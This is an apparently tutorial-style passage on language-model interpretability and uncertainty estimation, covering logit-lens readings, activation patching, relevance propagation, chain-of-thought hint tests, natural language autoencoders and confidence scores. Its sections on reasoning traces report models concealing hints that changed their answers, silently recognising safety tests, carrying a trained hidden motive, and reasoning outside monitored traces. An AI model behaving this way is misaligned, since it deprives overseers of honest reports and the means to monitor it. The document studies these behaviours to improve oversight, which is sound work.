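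### When a word becomes readable

Suppose a 32-layer chatbot with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has received the question about cough medicine and diabetes tablets, and has written "This syrup can raise your blood". These logit-lens readings are invented:

| Layer | Rank of "sugar" | Top word |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 38,000 | "stream" |
| 14 | 420 | "pressure" |
| 22 | 3 | "pressure" |
| 26 | 1 | "sugar" |
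| 32 | 1 | "sugar" |

A developer can conclude that "sugar" becomes readable as the top choice somewhere between layers 22 and 26. The table doesn't show that those layers caused the choice. Each layer adds an update Δ to the hidden state it receives, so the state at layer 26 is a running total:

*h*₂₆ = *h*₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ₂₆

Layer 10 may have copied information about diabetes from the question in a form that the output matrix can't decode, and layer 24 may only have converted it into one that it can. The rank of "sugar" could also have risen because a layer lowered the logit of "pressure" without raising that of "sugar".

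### Testing whether a layer caused the answer

The usual test of cause is activation patching, in which researchers copy part of one run of the model into another. To test layer 24 in the example, they could do this:

1. Run the chatbot on the original question and save the update that layer 24 adds at the word "blood".
2. Replace "diabetes" with "asthma" in the question and run the chatbot again with the same partial answer.
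3. Repeat the asthma run, but replace layer 24's update with the saved one.
4. Measure how far this moves the output back towards "sugar".

Suppose the logit of "sugar" is 1.2 above that of "pressure" in the diabetes run and 0.8 below it in the asthma run. If patching raises the gap from −0.8 to 0.7, it restores

(0.7 + 0.8) / (1.2 + 0.8) = 75%

of the difference. This is direct evidence that layer 24's update affects the choice. Copying the whole hidden state would be a weaker test of the layer, because the state also contains everything the earlier layers added. It would show that the information was present by layer 24 and that later layers used it, but not where it came from. Even the 75% applies to one pair of questions, and effects measured one layer at a time need not add up to 100%.

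Anthropic's researchers use a narrower version. They measure how strongly a hidden state points towards each of two words, swap the two values, and leave the rest of the state alone. They also report that when they suppress everything the Jacobian lens reads, a model can still write fluently but struggles with more complex reasoning. So these representations affect what the model can do. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* notes that the lens finds the variables in a computation but reveals little about how the network calculates them.

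### Passing the score back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the logit of the chosen word and works backwards. At each layer, it divides the score among the units that fed into it. For an ordinary layer with inputs *x*ᵢ and weights *w*ᵢⱼ, the basic rule is

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*x*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *x*ₖ*w*ₖⱼ) *R*ⱼ

where *R*ⱼ is the share of a unit in the upper layer and *R*ᵢ is the share of a unit in the layer below. If a unit with a share of 3 received +4 from one unit and −1 from another, those units get shares of 4 and −1. The total stays the same from layer to layer:

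Σᵢ *R*ᵢ (lower layer) = Σⱼ *R*ⱼ (upper layer)

For "sugar", with a logit of 3.2, the shares would add up to 3.2 at every layer, down to the words of the question. In practice, software often adds a small number to the denominator to avoid dividing by almost zero, so the shares add up to slightly less than the logit.

Transformers need extra rules because an attention step multiplies information from other words by attention weights. Both depend on the input, and the basic rule doesn't specify how to divide the score between them. AttnLRP supplies rules for attention and matrix products. Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026), in *LIG*, object that developers have to redesign such rules whenever the model or its implementation changes.

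Keeping the total constant doesn't ensure that the score is divided correctly. A rule that gave all 3.2 to the first word of the question would also preserve the total. As with SHAP, a developer has to change the input or the network to find out whether the shares predict anything.

### Following the flow within a layer

In a transformer layer, several attention heads collect information from other words, and a small network called the MLP then processes the result. Layer-wise integrated gradients (LIG), a method from Suzuki and colleagues, estimates how much each word contributes through each head.

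Ordinary integrated gradients need a single number as the output, but a head produces a list of numbers. LIG therefore uses the distance that this list moves from its baseline value. If *u*ⱼ(*a*) is a head's output at word *j* when the inputs are a fraction *a* of the way from the baseline to their real values, the contribution of word *i* is

IGᵢⱼ = Σ_d (*z*ᵢ,d − *z̄*ᵢ,d) ∫₀¹ ∂‖*u*ⱼ(*a*) − *u*ⱼ(0)‖ / ∂*z*ᵢ,d d*a*

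where *z*ᵢ is the hidden state of word *i*, *z̄*ᵢ is its baseline, and *d* runs over the entries in the list. The software does this for each head, repeats the process for the MLP to find each head's share of the layer's output, and scales both sets of contributions to add up to 1. It then multiplies along each path. Suppose "diabetes" supplies 70% of one head's output and 20% of another's, and the heads account for 60% and 40% of the layer's output. The word's contribution to the layer is then

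0.7 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.50

Suzuki and colleagues compared such products with contributions calculated for the whole layer at once, using 1,700 sentences and BERT-base, a 12-layer model that analyses text but does not write it. The baseline for attention mattered most. When the target word's own hidden state was the baseline throughout, the average distance between the two sets of contributions was 0.214. When the baseline for the whole layer was zeros, the best combination had an average distance of 0.769. The researchers warn against comparing these figures directly because the baseline also changes the scale.

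This checks only whether the method is consistent with itself, not whether it identifies what the model depends on. LIG also measures how far a word moves the next hidden state but not in which direction, so a word with a large contribution might move the state away from "sugar". In one example sentence, contributions came mainly from neighbouring words at first, from related phrases further away around layer 4, and from the whole sentence in layers 9 to 11. Suzuki and colleagues did not test whether this pattern holds generally.

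### Concepts that cross layers

A single idea may be spread over several layers and many internal features. Garg, Yu and Sajjad describe a tool for finding such ideas, CLVQ-VAE, in *Facilitating Audits of Language Models*. It takes hidden states from a lower layer, replaces each with the nearest entry in a learned dictionary, and tries to predict a higher layer's hidden states from those entries. "Great", "awesome" and "superb" should share an entry because they have the same effect on the higher layer.

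The team tested it on four models that classified reviews, toxic comments and news. Removing one concept reduced accuracy by up to 93%, so at least some concepts strongly affect the decision. People who saw only a word cloud of a concept guessed the model's decision 78% of the time, compared with 54% for concepts from an ordinary clustering method. The concepts also exposed mistakes. One review praised an actor's impersonations, but the model relied on a concept containing words such as "parody" and "fake" and classified the review as negative.

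### Do uncertain answers develop differently?

If a model settled on uncertain answers in later layers than confident ones, developers could treat late settling as a warning that an answer is uncertain. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, used the tuned lens to look for this difference in five models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions from 11 datasets. They treated wrong answers as uncertain.

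The probability of the model's eventual answer jumped at similar layers whether the answer was right or wrong, though it usually ended lower for wrong answers. Models tended to settle on wrong answers slightly later. Of the 85 correlations the paper lists between being wrong and settling late, 81 are positive, but only 27 exceed 0.3 and none reaches 0.5. For some models, this delay was larger on tasks they were better at. Wrong answers are also an imperfect stand-in for uncertainty, since they include confident mistakes and leave out lucky guesses.

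The layer at which a prediction settles also depends on the kind of word. In *LayerLens*, a master's project, Rathi (2026) tracked the rank of the correct next word through the 28 layers of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. Conjunctions settled at around layer 22 on average and proper nouns at around layer 28. Rathi also combined the ranks into an uncertainty score, which separated right from wrong predictions with an AUC of 0.815, compared with 0.778 for the final probability and 0.5 for guessing. But the score can't serve as a warning while a chatbot is writing, because calculating it requires knowing the correct next word.

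Hossain, Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *UAT-LITE*, take a different approach. They switch off random units in the network, a technique called dropout, and run the same input several times. Answers that vary a lot from run to run suggest uncertainty. They then divide the variance of the prediction *ŷ* among the layers:

*V*ₗ = E[Var(*ŷ* | *h*ₗ₋₁)], share of layer *l* = *V*ₗ / Σₖ *V*ₖ

Here the variance comes from the dropout in layer *l*, given the hidden state that enters it. The paper gives two examples from SQuAD 2.0, where a BERT-based model has to tell whether a passage answers a question. The figures add up to about 100% only if each is a single layer's share, so the table here presents them that way.

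| Layers | Share per layer, unanswerable question | Share per layer, answerable question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (input) | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| 1–4 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| 5–8 | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| 9–11 | 12.5% | 12.6% |
| 12 (output) | 2.1% | 2.3% |

Hossain and colleagues interpret the late layers' contribution as unresolved ambiguity in the unanswerable case and as confident reasoning in the answerable one. The shares are almost identical in the two cases, so the split can't support that distinction. The split also depends on the dropout rates the researchers chose, which were 10% for the input, 20% for attention and 30% for the MLPs. They describe the split as a diagnostic and warn against treating it as evidence of cause.

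### Where the signal is strongest

The depth at which an answer settles is therefore a poor guide to whether it is right, and the contents of the hidden state are a better one. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) compare four stages: the separate updates from attention heads and MLPs, the hidden state they add up to, the word probabilities, and the meanings of 20 sampled answers. Each step discards information. For example, adding up the updates hides which component contributed what, and grouping answers by meaning hides their wording.

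To see how much this matters, the researchers trained probes to predict whether answers were correct. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, and on the multiple-choice test MMLU. These are the AUROC scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where each row also includes the information in the rows below it:

| Information available to the probe | TriviaQA | PopQA | MMLU |
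|---|---|---|---|
| Separate updates | 0.910 | 0.960 | 0.807 |
| Hidden state | 0.908 | 0.965 | 0.807 |
| Word probabilities | 0.884 | 0.929 | 0.803 |
| Meanings of sampled answers | 0.871 | 0.922 | 0.796 |

Hidden states helped most with confident errors on the open-ended questions, the errors that output probabilities are most likely to miss. The gains were smaller for the other two models. On PopQA, Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 0.893 with meanings alone to 0.913 with everything. Separate updates contain all the information in the hidden state but scored slightly lower on PopQA, presumably because the probe could not use so much extra detail well.

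These results conflict less with those of Kim and colleagues than they seem to, because a lens reduces each hidden state to word probabilities, whereas a probe can use information that never reaches the output. Kim and colleagues' finding is evidence against detecting uncertainty from the timing of an answer, but it doesn't show whether a probe can detect it.

Researchers disagree more about which layer to use. In *SpanUQ* (2026), the signal peaks at layers 20–26 of 40 in Qwen3-14B. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) finds the peak 46–75% of the way through larger models, but at the last layer in the GPT-2 family. *DUD* (2026) places it in layers 22–26 for Qwen and Llama models and 28–39 for Gemma. In *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026), a gap between right and wrong answers appears several layers before the last layer, where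 it is widest.

Part of the disagreement comes from different measures. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that calibration often gets worse in the final layers, which could happen even if those layers rank answers well. The choice of layer may also matter less than the different peaks suggest. In *SpanUQ*, the best layers had an AUROC of about 0.90, the last few 0.87–0.88, and the first ten or so 0.83–0.86.

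A probe may also detect something other than correctness. After Google's Gemma 3 27B responded, its hidden states were far more strongly related to whether it had committed to an answer or abstained than to whether the answer was right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports a difference of about 17-fold in the variance explained. A model firmly committed to a wrong answer could therefore look certain.

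In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) try to identify what kind of uncertainty is present. They use the Jacobian lens to turn words of doubt and certainty into directions in the hidden states two-thirds of the way through the network. They then measure how closely each state points towards ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence or general doubt. Combining these measurements with the spread of the word probabilities gave an average AUROC of 0.711 across three reasoning models and four benchmarks. The length of the model's reasoning alone reached 0.686, because wrong answers tend to take longer. Among outputs of similar length, however, the AUROC for length fell to 0.524, while that for the combined score fell only to about 0.69. Adding one of the directions to the hidden states made models hesitate even over simple questions. This shows that the directions can cause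 hesitation, but doesn't prove that they cause it when a model hesitates unprompted.

### Explanations for developers and for users

All these readings are post-hoc, whereas the named parts of a concept bottleneck or of Steerling's concept layer are steps in the computation. Early-exit methods, which Kim and colleagues mention, also make a middle layer's word prediction part of the system, in order to save computation. If the software stops at layer 26 and outputs "sugar", the reading at layer 26 is the system's answer, but it still doesn't explain how the earlier layers produced the state at that layer.

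A developer can treat a rough reading as a lead and drop it if patching fails to confirm it. The person with diabetes can't test a reading this way, and learning that "sugar" became readable at layer 26 wouldn't help them decide whether to take the syrup. They might be able to use a statement that the answer would change if they didn't have diabetes. The developer should test that statement by changing that fact in the question and running the model again.

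Explanations for users also need to stay consistent when the attribution method changes. In *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience*, Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026) applied six attribution methods to the last layer of a model that classifies, with 72% accuracy, whether people have Alzheimer's disease. Because the results of such methods vary so much, the team trained another network to produce a single set of scores that is more stable, though not necessarily more faithful to the model.

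Any names in the explanation need testing on people, as Garg and colleagues did with their word clouds, and users should know how much of the output the named parts leave unexplained. A warning about uncertainty also has to be calibrated for the kind of question the user asked. Braun and colleagues say their readout is not a calibrated safety detector. Its categories could still be useful if people could tell from them what to do next. For instance, the chatbot could respond to a reading of "missing information" by asking which tablets the person takes, if tests showed that such questions led to better answers.

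## When a language model explains itself in words

Most people who use a chatbot will never see a concept score or a reading from one of the model's layers, but the chatbot can explain its answers in text that anyone can read. But the model generates this explanation the same way it generates any other text, and ordinary training does not check whether the explanation describes what the answer depended on.

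### Traces, summaries and justifications

Suppose the chatbot has told the person with diabetes that the cough medicine is safe. The explanation on the screen could be any of these:

- A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is text that the model writes before the answer, working through the problem in steps. Developers train reasoning models to write long traces by reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that earn a reward, usually for a correct final answer.
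- A summary is a shorter version that some chatbots show in place of the trace. A model writes it from the trace.
- A justification is text that the model writes after the answer, often because the user asked why.

A justification that a model writes after its answer can't have affected that answer. The model writes it from the conversation so far, and a different model could write one from the same text. A summary of a reasoning trace can be no more faithful than the trace itself, and it may leave out the step that affected the answer.

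The reasoning trace is closer to a built-in explanation, because it is part of the model's input while the model writes the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how Lanham and colleagues tested whether Claude models' answers depended on their traces by cutting the traces short, paraphrasing them and inserting mistakes. The dependence varied substantially between tasks. The question is also part of the input, so information can bypass the trace, as it can bypass a concept bottleneck that has a side channel. *Reasoning Theater*, a 2026 study cited in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), used probes to find models that settled on an answer early but continued to write reasoning.

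One design does tie the text to the answer. The model translates the question into a computer program, and ordinary software runs it to get the answer. For the refused loan, the program might divide $10,000 of debt by $28,000 of income and compare the result, 36%, with a limit of one third. The program is a faithful account of how the software got from the figures to the result, though the model may have translated the question wrongly. Young points out that the method does not work for open-ended questions, which nobody can turn into a program.

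### The hint test

Since nobody can read the real reasons off the network, researchers plant one:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a particular wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases where the answer changes to C.
4. Check whether the trace acknowledges the cue.

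The result is a disclosure rate:

disclosure rate = changed answers with an acknowledged hint / all changed answers

Papers usually call this the faithfulness rate, which suggests more than the test measures.

Turpin and colleagues (2023) added cues to a set of hard reasoning tasks, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert or example questions whose correct options followed a pattern. The cues shifted the models' answers but did not appear in the written reasoning.

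Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added six kinds of hint to questions from MMLU and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning traces mentioned the hints that changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space does not explain the omissions. Further reinforcement learning for correct answers raised these rates modestly before they levelled off. When such training made models rely more on hints because using them earned reward, the traces mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

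### Disclosure in twelve open models

Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 questions from the same two sources. Hints in the text changed 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found that the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size hardly predicted it.

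The results depended heavily on the kind of hint and the counting method. The second method in the table first searches for telltale words such as "professor", then passes only the remaining traces to a panel of three language models.

| Hint | Changed answers | Disclosed, by the judge | Disclosed, by word search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
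| A professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question contain an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading program expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got the answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

For the professor hint, the disclosure rates from the word search and the judge differ by 43 points. The word search counted any mention of the hint, while the judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. A trace that mentions the professor but presents the answer as independent work would count as disclosure in the search but might not for the judge. A disclosure rate therefore means little without the definition of disclosure used. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8% in Young's study, nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. The rise isn't evidence of progress, because Young's hints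 were more explicit, the criteria were probably broader, and the model may have changed in the meantime.

In some of the silent cases, the model may not have used the hint. Young compared one run without each hint with one run that included it, and on a hard question a model might switch to option C for some other reason. The true disclosure rates would then be somewhat higher.

For ordinary users, the pattern across hints matters more than the average, because models disclosed hints that looked like cheating far more often than social hints, which are the kind that normal conversations contain. If the person with diabetes writes that their pharmacist thinks the syrup is fine, that remark could change the answer to yes while the trace discusses only the ingredients. Another study that Young cites found an even sharper split on 445 logic puzzles, where DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints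 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

Users often see only the final answer, which mentions the hint much less often than the reasoning trace does. A developer who hides the trace therefore hides most of the disclosure. In a rough keyword search, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, but a simpler possibility is that a short answer to a multiple-choice question leaves out most of the reasoning, including the hint.

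### What silence about a hint can mean

A trace that omits the hint may still be right about everything else. To separate incomplete traces from unfaithful ones, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) generates 128 traces for each question and estimates how often at least one in a group of *k* would disclose the hint. With a professor's opinion as the hint, this rate rose to nearly 90% at *k* = 16 for Google's small Gemma 3 4B model but stayed below 50% for the other two models. Extra traces made little difference with two other hints, one made of black squares and one hidden in metadata.

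Part of that rise is plain arithmetic. If a model discloses a hint in one trace out of ten, the chance of at least one disclosure in 16 independent attempts is

1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 81%

So a high figure shows that the model can mention the hint, but a user who reads only one trace instead of 16 may not see it. The flat results are more worrying because they suggest that some influences almost never appear in the text.

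A hint can also change the answer without any single sentence in the trace being false. *Thought Branches* (2025) lists several possibilities: the hint may lead to an obviously illogical step, change how the trace frames the question at the start, affect how it weighs the evidence near the end, or add a slight bias throughout. To tell these apart, researchers can cut the trace at different points, have the model finish it many times from each, and count the answers. If the share of C answers jumps from 30% to 70% after one sentence, that sentence is worth examining. If the share rises by a few points per sentence, a reader could check every line and find nothing wrong.

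Baker and colleagues, cited by Young, argue that a trace can help monitors catch bad behaviour even if it leaves out part of the computation. But a high disclosure rate doesn't show that traces are faithful in general, because the test covers only the cues that researchers planted. Arcuschin and colleagues, also cited by Young, found that traces were frequently unfaithful on natural prompts too.

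### Training a model to describe its own computation

Ordinary training doesn't reward accurate self-description, so researchers have tried adding that reward. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, took the correct answers from existing interpretability methods and trained models to reproduce them in words. They covered three types of explanation:

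- What does a feature in the hidden states respond to? The correct answers were mostly existing labels for sparse-autoencoder features.
- What happens if part of a hidden state changes? The researchers patched activations from "Rome is the capital of" into "Paris is the capital of" and recorded whether the next word changed, and to what.
- What happens without part of the input? They added a line such as "Hint: A" to MMLU questions and compared the answers with and without it.

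For a question *q* with the correct explanation *E*, training minimises

loss = −log *p*(*E* | *q*)

which raises the probability that the explaining model gives to *E*. The model under study stays fixed. "Explaining itself" therefore means that a further-trained copy describes the original.

Li and colleagues then tested whether a model explains itself better than another model can. For Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, these are the shares of explanations that were right both about whether the output changed and about the new output:

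| Explaining model | Patched hidden states | Removed hints |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B described its own features better than Qwen did, scoring 76.2 to Qwen's 70.3 on a 100-point scale, so Qwen isn't simply the better explainer. The advantage doesn't seem limited to self-explanation, though. Two close relatives of Llama 3.1 8B scored about 77 on the same features, while the much larger Llama 3.1 70B reached 74.1 at best. The researchers think the advantage depends on how similar the explaining model's hidden states are to those of the model being explained. Self-explanation also needed less data. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama 3.1 8B reached 71% of its final score, while Qwen reached 35% of its own.

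The hint results are the most reliable, because the correct answers came from running the model with and without the hint. Anyone who can run the model could therefore get those answers the same way, without training an explainer. Self-description would be more useful if it revealed an influence that nobody had thought to test, but the questions here named the hint in advance. The feature descriptions rely on labels that the researchers themselves found noisy. Li and colleagues say that such descriptions must always be checked by more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

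A model's ability to report on its own processing may also be limited. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents evidence that a model can report only a small, privileged set of its internal representations, while much more of its processing is automatic.

### Translating hidden states into text

Most of what a hidden state contains has no known correct description to train on. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders get around this by testing whether a description holds enough information to rebuild the hidden state. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the procedure:

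1. Run the model on a text and save the hidden state *h* from a middle or late layer.
2. A copy of the model, the verbalizer, turns *h* into a few paragraphs of text, *z*.
3. A second, shortened copy, the reconstructor, receives only *z* and produces an estimate *ĥ*.
4. Train both copies to make the error ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² smaller.

This works on the same principle as a sparse autoencoder, but uses text instead of a list of features. The finished versions accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the hidden states.

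That score doesn't measure whether the text is true, or even readable, so the two copies could have learned a private code. Before the main training, the researchers trained them on summaries of ordinary text, which helped keep the output in normal language. The researchers later paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. This made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

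The researchers also edited an explanation to see whether the model's output would change to match. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation at that point already mentioned a rabbit. They replaced the rabbit with a mouse, reconstructed a hidden state from each version of the explanation, and added the difference between the two to the model's actual hidden state. This worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The result is evidence that the explanation captured something the model used, but not that every sentence in it was right.

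Developers have already used such explanations to trace a fault. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another language to a prompt in English. The explanations mentioned that language long before any of it appeared in the output, as if the user's native language were in question. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the reply.

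Individual claims in the explanations are much less dependable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations made false statements about the input text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. One explanation, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Broad themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. A reader can catch a false claim about the input by rereading the text, but a false claim about the model's reasoning is harder to catch because there is no text to compare it with.

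That is a problem for the method's most striking use, detecting when a model treats a safety test as a test but doesn't say so in its text. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the explanations showed signs of this in 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions during coding, although the model's own text never did. The figure was 26% for problems from a well-known coding benchmark and under 1% for real conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not directly check whether the explanations were right, but when they made the test prompts more realistic, the signs became rarer, as expected if the method works.

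In another experiment, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motive and had an automated auditor look for it. The new method raised the auditor's success rate from less than 3% to 12–15%, so most audits still failed. The method also takes a lot of computation, since the verbalizer generates hundreds of tokens for every hidden state it describes.

Demand for such tools is growing because the newest models reveal less in their traces. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found the traces of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. Current models may therefore have lower disclosure rates than the models of early 2026. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring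 that inspects a model's hidden states directly. Natural language autoencoders do this, but their explanations can be wrong, so Anthropic tries to confirm what they suggest by independent methods before fully trusting it.

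## Getting a confidence score from a language model

Even a faithful explanation would not show the person with diabetes how likely the chatbot's "yes" is to be right. Developers can estimate this likelihood from the probabilities the model assigns to the words in its answer, from how well several of its answers to the same question agree, or from a confidence score the model writes when asked. They can also train the model to give better confidence scores.

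### Three reasons for a spread of answers

A chatbot may produce different answers to the same question for quite different reasons:

- **The question is ambiguous.** "Is this syrup safe with my tablets?" has different answers for different tablets.
- **The model lacks knowledge.** Its training text may never have mentioned how the two medicines interact.
- **Several wordings are correct.** "Yes, it's safe" and "You can take both" give the same advice.

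Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that ambiguity requires asking the user for clarification, whereas missing knowledge requires searching or letting someone else decide. Differences in wording alone require no action. A single confidence score can't show which response is appropriate.

Statisticians call the uncertainty in the task itself aleatoric, and the uncertainty due to a model's ignorance epistemic. In theory, they can separate the two by comparing many plausible versions *θ* of the model:

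H(E_θ[*p*(*y* | *x*, *θ*)]) = E_θ[H(*p*(*y* | *x*, *θ*))] + I(*y*; *θ* | *x*)

H is entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. The first term on the right is the average spread within each version (aleatoric uncertainty), and the second is how much the versions' predictions differ (epistemic uncertainty). But a company normally runs only one version of its chatbot, so the second term is zero even if the model has learned nothing about the medicine. Developers can train several versions to avoid this, but doing so is expensive. Most of the methods they use in practice combine both kinds of uncertainty into one number.

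### Token probabilities

The cheapest score comes from the probabilities that the model has already calculated for the tokens in its answer. Software can multiply them, which gives the probability of the exact wording, or take their geometric mean, which corrects for length:

score = exp((1/*T*) Σₜ ln *p*ₜ)

where *T* is the number of tokens. The choice matters. An answer of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a product of 0.36 and a geometric mean of 0.71. For an answer of twelve tokens at 0.9 each, the product is 0.28 and the mean is 0.90. The short answer therefore looks better by one formula and worse by the other.

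Neither formula accounts for different wordings of the same answer. Suppose the chatbot gives "Yes" a probability of 40%, "Yes, it's safe" 35% and "You can take both" 25%. All three mean that the syrup is safe. Another chatbot gives "Yes" 40% and "No" 60%. "Yes" gets the same score from both, although only the second chatbot is uncertain whether the syrup is safe.

Scores from reasoning models, by contrast, tend to be too high. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) averaged the token probabilities of a model's final answers to HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. The model had usually settled on an answer in its reasoning trace, so it gave the tokens of that answer a high probability when it repeated them. It was right 63% of the time, and its calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) was 0.36.

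Yet the same scores had an AUROC of 0.72 (0.5 is guessing), the highest of any method in that test. They separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well even though they were not calibrated, and rescaling methods such as temperature scaling may correct the numbers afterwards. The AUROC was lower, at 0.60, on other kinds of question.

A related method, P(True), prompts the model to say whether its own answer is true and uses the probability of "true" as the confidence score. This avoids the problem of wording but requires a second call to the model and depends on how well the model can judge its own answers. Both methods need token probabilities, so they can't be used with services that return only text.

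### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, describe the procedure, which they take from work by Farquhar and colleagues:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of words.
2. Take the answers in order. Use a second model or a simple rule to compare each one with the first member of every existing group.
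3. Put the answer into the first group that matches in meaning, or start a new group.
4. Calculate the share *p*ₘ of answers in each group, and then the entropy:

SE = −Σₘ *p*ₘ ln *p*ₘ

Suppose seven of ten answers say that the syrup is safe, two say that it isn't, and one says that it depends on the dose. The semantic entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten answers with the same meaning would have an entropy of 0 nats, and ten that all differ in meaning would have 2.30. Some versions weight each group by the probabilities of its answers instead of the number of answers, which again requires access to token probabilities.

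Yu and colleagues convert entropy into a confidence score with exp(−SE), which is 0.45 in this example. Another reasonable score is the share of answers in the largest group, which is 0.70. Neither figure can be read as the probability that "safe" is right until someone has checked such scores against questions with known answers.

If the model has learned a false claim about the syrup and repeats it in all ten answers, the entropy is 0 and the confidence score is 100%. More samples won't help, because the method measures only how consistent the answers are. It works to the extent that a model's wrong answers vary more than its correct ones.

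Two similar methods, Deg and EigV, compare every pair of answers. Deg is based on their average similarity. In the syrup example, if each pair counts as either the same or different, and each answer is also paired with itself, the average similarity is (7² + 2² + 1²) / 10² = 0.54. EigV estimates the number of separate meanings, which is 3 here. Both can work with partial similarity, so they don't have to assign each answer to a single group.

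### Asking the model for a number

The simplest method is to have the model write a confidence score after its answer. This needs no special access and only one call, but the scores tend to be far too high. Damani and colleagues tried it with Qwen2.5-7B before any further training. The model answered 40% of their HotpotQA questions correctly, but its scores were inflated, with a calibration error of 0.53. They also barely separated correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.54.

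Ordinary reinforcement learning for correct answers raised the accuracy to 63%, but the AUROC fell to 0.50. The calibration error was 0.37, the same as if the model had written "100%" after every answer. This training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the stated confidence, so the model loses no reward by guessing confidently.

Lin and colleagues cite more encouraging results from 2022, when Kadavath and colleagues found that large enough models were roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions with suitable prompts. Kadavath and colleagues also found that training on human feedback could make the models more overconfident.

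The confidence scores that a model states are also unstable. Yu and colleagues found that a model gave different scores to answers with the same meaning, even after it was trained to state its confidence accurately. For a single answer, the model assigned substantial probability to several different scores, so the one a user saw depended partly on chance.

Chatbots more often express doubt in words. Even if a model uses a phrase such as "I think" differently from people, the phrase could be informative if the model always uses it at about the same level of confidence. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested this on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 11 datasets. They measured confidence in a sentence by the share of resampled answers that did not contradict it, then averaged this over all sentences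 containing a given phrase.

These averages differed from the model's measured confidence by 0.08 to 0.16 on new questions from the same dataset and by 0.12 to 0.29 on other datasets. Gemini 3.1 Pro had some of the smallest errors, partly because its phrases all corresponded to similar levels of confidence, which makes them easy to predict but not very informative.

Most models did rank their phrases fairly consistently from one dataset to another, but much of this came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When the researchers left out sentences without a hedge, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. A user of such a model could learn something from whether it hedges, but little from whether it writes "perhaps" or "probably". Because the study compared phrases with consistency, not correctness, even a perfectly consistent hedge could miss mistakes that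 the model repeats, as semantic entropy does.

### Proper scoring rules

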